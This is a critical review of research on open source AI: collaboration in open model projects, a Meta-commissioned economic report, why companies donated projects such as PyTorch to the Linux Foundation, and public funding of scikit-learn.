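A count of commits can miss much of the work that goes into a model. BLOOM had 18 committers on the Hub, but more than 1,000 volunteers helped develop the model and its training data, and most of their work doesn't appear in the model's repository.

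Osborne later returned to this problem in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama and Ant Group's models to the National Library of Norway and Masakhane, a grassroots initiative working on African languages.

The interviews revealed collaboration on models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community work. EleutherAI, for example, maintains a widely used program for testing language models, and the French government gave BigScience subsidised time on a supercomputer. Masakhane's members work together through Slack, a mailing list and Google Groups, none of which appears in Hub data.

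Linåker and colleagues found that collaboration usually starts with a small, selected group and widens after release. Training a model from scratch requires expensive hardware and specialist skills, while many more people can fine-tune the finished model, translate test questions or report failures. This fits Ye and Zhou's evidence that outsiders discuss and adapt models but seldom change the originals. It also suggests that anyone who wants more public participation should look at data and evaluation work, which contributors can divide up more easily.

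The study cannot show how common such collaboration is because Linåker and colleagues chose mature projects that worked openly with others, starting from a list of the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria. Their interviewees described their own projects. One of the four authors, Ben Burtenshaw, works at Hugging Face, whose SmolLM is among the 14. The interviews are good evidence that Hub commits miss important work, but they don't overturn the finding that most of the Hub's models attract little or no collaboration.

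### The economic report

Osborne and his colleague Anna Hermansen also wrote *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a 2025 Linux Foundation report on what open source AI does for the businesses that use it. Meta states in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) that it commissioned the report.

Hermansen and Osborne's economic report reviews existing industry, academic and open source research, according to Frank Nagle's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). Nagle is an economist at MIT who also advises the Linux Foundation. The report has no single sample, so its figures are only as reliable as the surveys and studies it draws on.

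Its best-known figure is that 89% of organisations using AI use open source AI in some form. According to Meta's *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios, these organisations have "some form of open source technology" in their AI infrastructure, which doesn't necessarily mean they run open models. A company that uses PyTorch to build a private model might count. This would fit Osborne's broad use of "open source AI", but it makes such a high figure unsurprising. Nagle gives a separate figure for open models, which about 63% of companies use.

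The report's main claim about cost is that two-thirds of organisations consider open source AI cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. Nearly half give savings as a reason for choosing it, but Nagle and Meta describe this group differently. In Nagle's version, it is nearly half of organisations, and savings are "a primary reason". In Meta's, it is nearly half of "those organizations", which could mean nearly half of the two-thirds, and so only about a third of all organisations.

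Neither Nagle nor Meta names the survey that produced the 89% and two-thirds figures, or gives the number of respondents. One possible source is the Linux Foundation's *2024 Generative AI Survey* (2024), which sought professionals familiar with how their organisations use generative AI and offered them 30% off the foundation's training courses. Such a survey probably attracts people who already like open source, so if the figures come from it, they may be too high for businesses in general.

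Much of the other evidence that Nagle discusses alongside the report is about software or AI in general, rather than open source AI. He cites his earlier estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. He also discusses studies in which AI cuts a business unit's costs by more than half, or raises the wages of people who can use it by over 20%. These studies would support the case for open models only if open models produced those benefits as well as closed ones do, or more cheaply.

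A manager's opinion that open source AI is cheaper is useful evidence about why the company chose it. It can also reflect costs that a price list leaves out, such as the engineers who keep a model running. But few companies run the same project with both an open and a closed model, so most respondents can only guess what the alternative would have cost. Those who have already chosen an open model also have a motive to believe that it saved money. The survey answer doesn't give the size of the saving either.

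Published prices support the general claim that open models are cheaper, though the saving varies greatly with the models compared and the task. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, puts the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Its comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows a two-point gap at 30% of the price. 凤凰网 describes a web page design test in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens (word fragments), and Fable 5 cost $50. These prices leave out staff costs and the expense of running a model on one's own machines.

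Meta had an obvious interest in the result. In a message on Axios, it used the report to promote Llama as open source AI, a disputed label, and boasted of 1.2 billion downloads. That is a good reason to check the underlying studies before relying on the report's findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. The report leaves the cost question partly open and recommends a detailed comparison of open and proprietary AI across industries, company sizes and regions.

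## Why companies open their AI software, and who pays to maintain it

Companies that give away AI software often say that they are "democratising AI". Osborne takes four meanings of the phrase from earlier work by Seger and colleagues:

- Use: making AI easier to use, for example through a chatbot or downloadable weights.
- Development: making AI easier to build, for example by releasing models and software libraries.
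- Profits: sharing the money that AI earns with its users and the people it affects.
- Governance: sharing decisions about AI with a wider group, including the people it affects.

When companies call their AI software open, most mean that others can use it or help develop it. A company can publish all of a program's code and still decide alone which changes to accept and which hardware to support. Donating a project to a non-profit foundation mainly changes who governs it, because the software is usually open source already.

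### Why companies donate projects

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, asked why companies give up control of their AI software. He studied 43 AI projects donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. Forty-two went to its LF AI & Data branch, and PyTorch got its own foundation.

Osborne collected 40 of the pitches donors made to the foundation's technical council and 37 blog posts announcing donations. Maintainers, the developers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, answered a questionnaire for 16 of the projects. He also interviewed ten maintainers from seven projects and two members of the foundation's staff.

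Osborne sorted the motives he found into social, economic and technological ones, and separated those of individual developers from those of their employers.

| | Individual developers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Interest in AI and open source, giving something back, personal reputation | Open governance, giving something back, company reputation, joining a community of companies |
| Economic | Career benefits, the foundation's support services | New contributors, lower development costs, more varied funding, support services, recruitment, competitive advantage |
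| Technological | Keeping the project alive, access to better collaboration tools | Wider adoption, faster innovation, better software, compatibility with other products, influence over industry standards |

All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was an important motive for their company. Wider adoption came next (88%), followed by the foundation's support services (87%), open governance (81%) and reputation (75%). Osborne concludes that companies care most about recruiting contributors. But the percentages only show how many respondents thought each motive was important, so they don't show which one mattered most. The pitches and blog posts he quotes don't show this either, because he doesn't count the motives in them.

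Managers made the decision to donate in 44% of the projects surveyed, and developers made it in 38%. According to the interviews, one maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, donated it because he was leaving the company after a reorganisation and wanted the project to survive. Kedro came from a consultancy whose clients worried that nobody would maintain it if the team disappeared. Its maintainers were also pleased that they could use Slack and Discord without dealing with their employer's bureaucracy once the foundation hosted the project.

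Several interviewees doubted that donating software brings much free labour. One had rejected outside contributions as too poor to use, and another said that newcomers need mentoring, which takes the company time and money. A third said that the original inventors still do most of the work after a donation. These accounts suggest that companies don't open their software simply to exploit volunteers, although some plainly hope for free help.

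Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation when he studied it, which he discloses in the paper. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the study, he told interviewees that it was independent, and two academic advisers reviewed his interpretations. He admits that some bias may remain. The sample is probably a bigger problem than his job, since everyone in it had chosen the Linux Foundation. A company that had considered donating a project but decided against it might have described what foundations offer less favourably.

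### Meta gives up PyTorch

PyTorch is the library that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta released it in 2016 and announced in September 2022 that it was transferring the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's first governing board had representatives from Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The board took over business decisions, while technical leadership stayed with the existing maintainers. Meta's products run on PyTorch, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could give changes final approval, according to Yue and Nagle's *Igniting Innovation* (2025). The transfer therefore gave other large technology companies a vote on PyTorch's future but left much of the daily control with Meta. It did little for the people affected by AI, whom Seger and colleagues include in their definition of democratic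 governance.

No PyTorch maintainer answered Osborne's questionnaire, so his evidence about why Meta donated PyTorch is largely guesses by people on other projects. Some thought Meta wanted board members to invest more in PyTorch. One Kedro maintainer thought the aim was "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing library. In his thesis, Osborne goes further and presents the donation as an example of how companies can use governance against rivals. Speculation by outsiders is weak support for that claim, particularly as Google joined the board at the start.

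Yue and Nagle suggest a less dramatic explanation, which they also call speculative. Meta valued control while nobody knew how AI would make money. By 2022 this was clearer, and Meta valued other companies' help more than control.

They also measured what happened next, using the records of 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. Osborne cites an earlier version of their paper as finding no net increase in activity, but the April 2025 draft reports a small net increase in contributors. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25%, while Meta's rose at first and then fell sharply. The researchers seem unsure how to describe Meta's decline, which the September 2024 abstract on Nagle's (2024) publication page calls "significant" and the abstract of the 2025 draft calls "small".

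Meta employees have made 71% of all commits to PyTorch, and employees of other companies have made 18%. If other companies' commits rose in line with their participation, a fall of just over 6% in Meta's commits would cancel out the gain.

Almost all of that gain came from chip makers. Yue and Nagle explain this through what economists call the hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that code is worthless if PyTorch's owner later drops support for them. While Meta had sole control, a chip maker risked losing its investment. Participation by app developers and cloud companies didn't change. They had less to fear because they rely only on PyTorch's general functions, which its licence lets them keep using.

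The pattern fits the theory, but the timing makes it hard to be sure. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the announcement, and demand for AI chips soared, giving chip makers a strong reason to work on PyTorch whoever controlled it. Yue and Nagle partly allow for such trends by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, but the comparison doesn't help if chip makers were moving their effort from one to the other. They also have only a year of data after the transfer. The paper discloses that Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation.

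### Rivals working on the same code

The chip makers' worries also appear in a study of PyTorch before the transfer. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) compared PyTorch with TensorFlow and with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and fine-tuning models. They analysed commits up to September 2022 and interviewed ten developers from outside companies, out of 350 invited. The company in charge of each project made roughly 80% or more of its commits.

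They found three kinds of collaboration between companies:

- Strategic collaboration serves both companies' business interests. Chip makers, for example, held regular private meetings with Meta's PyTorch team to discuss forthcoming releases.
- Contractual collaboration is paid work. Meta hired the software consultancy Quansight to help develop PyTorch, and Quansight became the largest contributor after Meta.
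- Non-strategic collaboration happens without direction from an employer. A developer may fix a bug that got in the way at work, or contribute as a hobby.

Google and Nvidia compete in AI chips, but Google worked with Nvidia to make TensorFlow run well on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia led the market, and if TensorFlow had run badly on its chips, developers could have switched to PyTorch.

This kind of cooperation puts outsiders at a disadvantage. One developer struggled to contribute to chip-related features because the discussions referred to confidential information. The same developer said that when an AMD bug slowed their team's work, the team would ask Meta to confine AMD's engineers to AMD's own part of the code. Meta handled disputes between participants while being a participant itself, which helps explain why other companies might prefer a foundation in that role.

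They also feared a change of licence. Hugging Face moved text-generation-inference, its program for running language models, from Apache 2.0 to a restrictive licence without consulting contributors. A handful of companies responded by continuing development from their own copy of the code. One developer interviewed said such a change could never have happened at a foundation.

Under the Quansight contract, Meta paid for some of the work that Yue and Nagle count as coming from outside companies. They classify Quansight as an outside company that uses PyTorch, and it made 3,703 commits between April 2020 and September 2023, more than any other outside company except Nvidia. Quansight had only 22 of the roughly 300 contributors in its category, so classifying it this way probably doesn't change their main result, but it does make PyTorch look less dependent on Meta than it was.

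### The French state and scikit-learn

Scikit-learn is a free library of standard machine-learning methods for tasks such as sorting data into categories and predicting numbers. A community of developers runs it, with no parent company. In *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, Osborne (2024) followed scikit-learn's funding for 17 months, from November 2021 to April 2023. He conducted 25 interviews, visited the team's office near Paris twice and read private documents about the funding. His thesis version of the study lists 12 interviewees, so he presumably spoke to some of them more than once.

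Inria, France's national computer science institute, had spent about €1.5 million supporting the scikit-learn library since 2010. In November 2021 the French government announced a grant of €32 million, more than 20 times as much. The grant was for expanding scikit-learn and developing other open source data science tools, though Osborne often describes it as money for scikit-learn. He doesn't say how much would go to each.

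The officials first wanted scikit-learn to expand into deep learning, the use of large neural networks, so that France would have a "sovereign" alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused because their expertise was in other kinds of machine learning and they wanted enough of the money to go to maintenance, and the officials accepted this.

The government also wanted free data science tools that would not compete with those sold by French companies. This condition was harder to deal with, because the maintainers could hardly make a good free tool that didn't compete with paid ones.

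The maintainers were still waiting for the money at Osborne's last interview, 17 months after the announcement. One official explained that the finance ministry wanted a measurable return on a product with no market price, and that approval had taken months. Scikit-learn could wait because it had other funders, but its community manager feared that such a delay could end a project with less funding.

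This delay weakens one of Osborne's conclusions. He writes that the grant "has enabled long-term planning" for hiring and development. The maintainers may well have made plans, but none of the money had arrived, so he could not have observed its effects. His evidence is about negotiating a grant and waiting for it.

### Company sponsors and the limits on them

Companies can join a scikit-learn consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year. Members have included Microsoft, Nvidia, the insurer AXA and the fashion house Chanel. They join to help maintain a tool they depend on, to build goodwill that may help with hiring, and to influence the tool's development. Nvidia also pays a full-time maintainer, who is working to make scikit-learn run on its chips.

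Sponsors sit on a technical committee that helps plan the project's future, but the committee can't overrule the maintainers when two-thirds of them agree. The maintainers listen to requests without promising to act on them. For example, when sponsors asked for help running models in commercial products, the team held a workshop and kept the final decision for itself. Two maintainers recalled a sponsor who wanted the documentation to link to its website and products. They regarded this as free advertising and would not accept it. An earlier dispute ended with a company leaving the consortium.

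Companies that contribute only code can add to the maintainers' workload, because someone has to review it. Google's employees proposed more changes to scikit-learn than any other organisation's, yet Google had neither joined the consortium nor sponsored a maintainer. The community manager said that the big American and Chinese contributors would help more if they did either. Google had, however, paid for student projects, including the one that started the library in 2007.

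Osborne draws practical advice from all this:

- Governments should pay for maintenance as well as new features, and consult maintainers while they are designing a grant.
- Companies should sponsor a maintainer or join a project's consortium, even at the lowest level.
- Maintainers should seek several kinds of funding and have rules that limit what any funder can demand.

The advice to governments has the best support, since talking to the maintainers earlier could have prevented the argument about deep learning. The advice to maintainers is sensible but difficult for most of them to follow. Scikit-learn is famous, has had the support of a national institute since 2010, and can attract sponsors that a little-known library can't. One interviewee mentioned OpenBLAS, a mathematical library that many other projects rely on but only two people maintain. The scikit-learn case doesn't show how those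 two would find a varied set of funders.

Osborne acknowledges that he studied a single case, which limits how far his findings apply, and that he could interview only three sponsors. He argues that case studies produce ideas that may apply elsewhere, rather than statistics about all projects. This is fair, but those ideas still need testing on projects that failed to get funding, or whose maintainers regretted accepting it. In the thesis, he recommends studying cases where funding did not help.

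### Measuring what public money does

Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source*, explain how a government could assess whether its grants work. They advise evaluators to start with the purpose of the funding and the type of project, then look for social, economic and technological effects over periods from under a year to more than three years. Some effects may be bad, such as when paying a few people discourages volunteers. They also recommend looking beyond counts of code changes, which miss things like burnout and mentoring. They have a stake in the subject and disclose it. Sharratt works for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, and two of the four authors belong to a group that evaluates an EU funding programme.

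*Measuring the Invisible* (2026) has since tested the effects of the German agency's main fund. The money increased commits, proposed changes and new issues, but it didn't bring in more contributors or help projects clear their backlogs faster. The toolkit's first step helps interpret these results. The fund succeeded if its purpose was to let existing maintainers do more work, but not if it was to make projects less dependent on a few people. An increase in commits is also fairly easy to achieve when a programme pays developers to write code.

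### The argument for public AI

In the conclusion to his thesis, Osborne argues that open source has helped a handful of powerful companies entrench their influence over AI. These companies set the terms on which others use their technology, and outsiders' improvements make their products more valuable. Funding open source software alone would not change this, because large models also need expensive chips, computing power and data. He therefore agrees with the Public AI Network, a campaign group, that governments must invest at every layer of the technology.

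Osborne thinks that access to AI tools is not enough if a few powerful companies still control how the technology develops. He partly accepts the argument that these companies gave researchers and small firms tools they could never have afforded to build, and he writes that commercial contributions have "certainly played a major role" in spreading advanced AI beyond those companies.

Osborne's studies show clearly that companies open their software for commercial reasons. They are weaker evidence that openness entrenches the largest companies, because a company can act out of self-interest and still lose some of its power. Meta, for example, gave up some control over PyTorch, and outside chip makers became more involved. Osborne also relies on the concentration of downloads on the Hugging Face Hub as evidence of entrenchment, and writes in his thesis that a handful of industry leaders developed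 the most downloaded models. But his Hub study gives stronger evidence that a few models dominate than that a few companies do. He also doesn't compare the largest companies' position with what it would have been had they kept everything closed, which he would need to do to show that openness strengthened them.

He is also unsure what governments should fund. He praises BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French state supercomputer, and SEA-LION, a Singapore-funded family of models for South-East Asian languages, as proof that public support can produce large open models. But he doubts whether more of them would be justified, given their cost and the damage that AI's supply chain does to the environment and local communities. He thinks competing with the biggest companies on computing power would be expensive and "perhaps futile". He prefers a proposal by scikit-learn co-founder Varoquaux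 and colleagues to concentrate on smaller models that run on ordinary hardware.

This preference is hard to reconcile with his call for investment at every layer. A government that built only small models would need far less public computing power, and Osborne gives no costs or order of priority. Such a government could also fine-tune a model that a company had already released, which would be even cheaper but leave it dependent on that company for the next version. His research better supports more modest spending on the maintenance of shared software such as scikit-learn, because he can point to particular people who needed the money and could say how they would use it.
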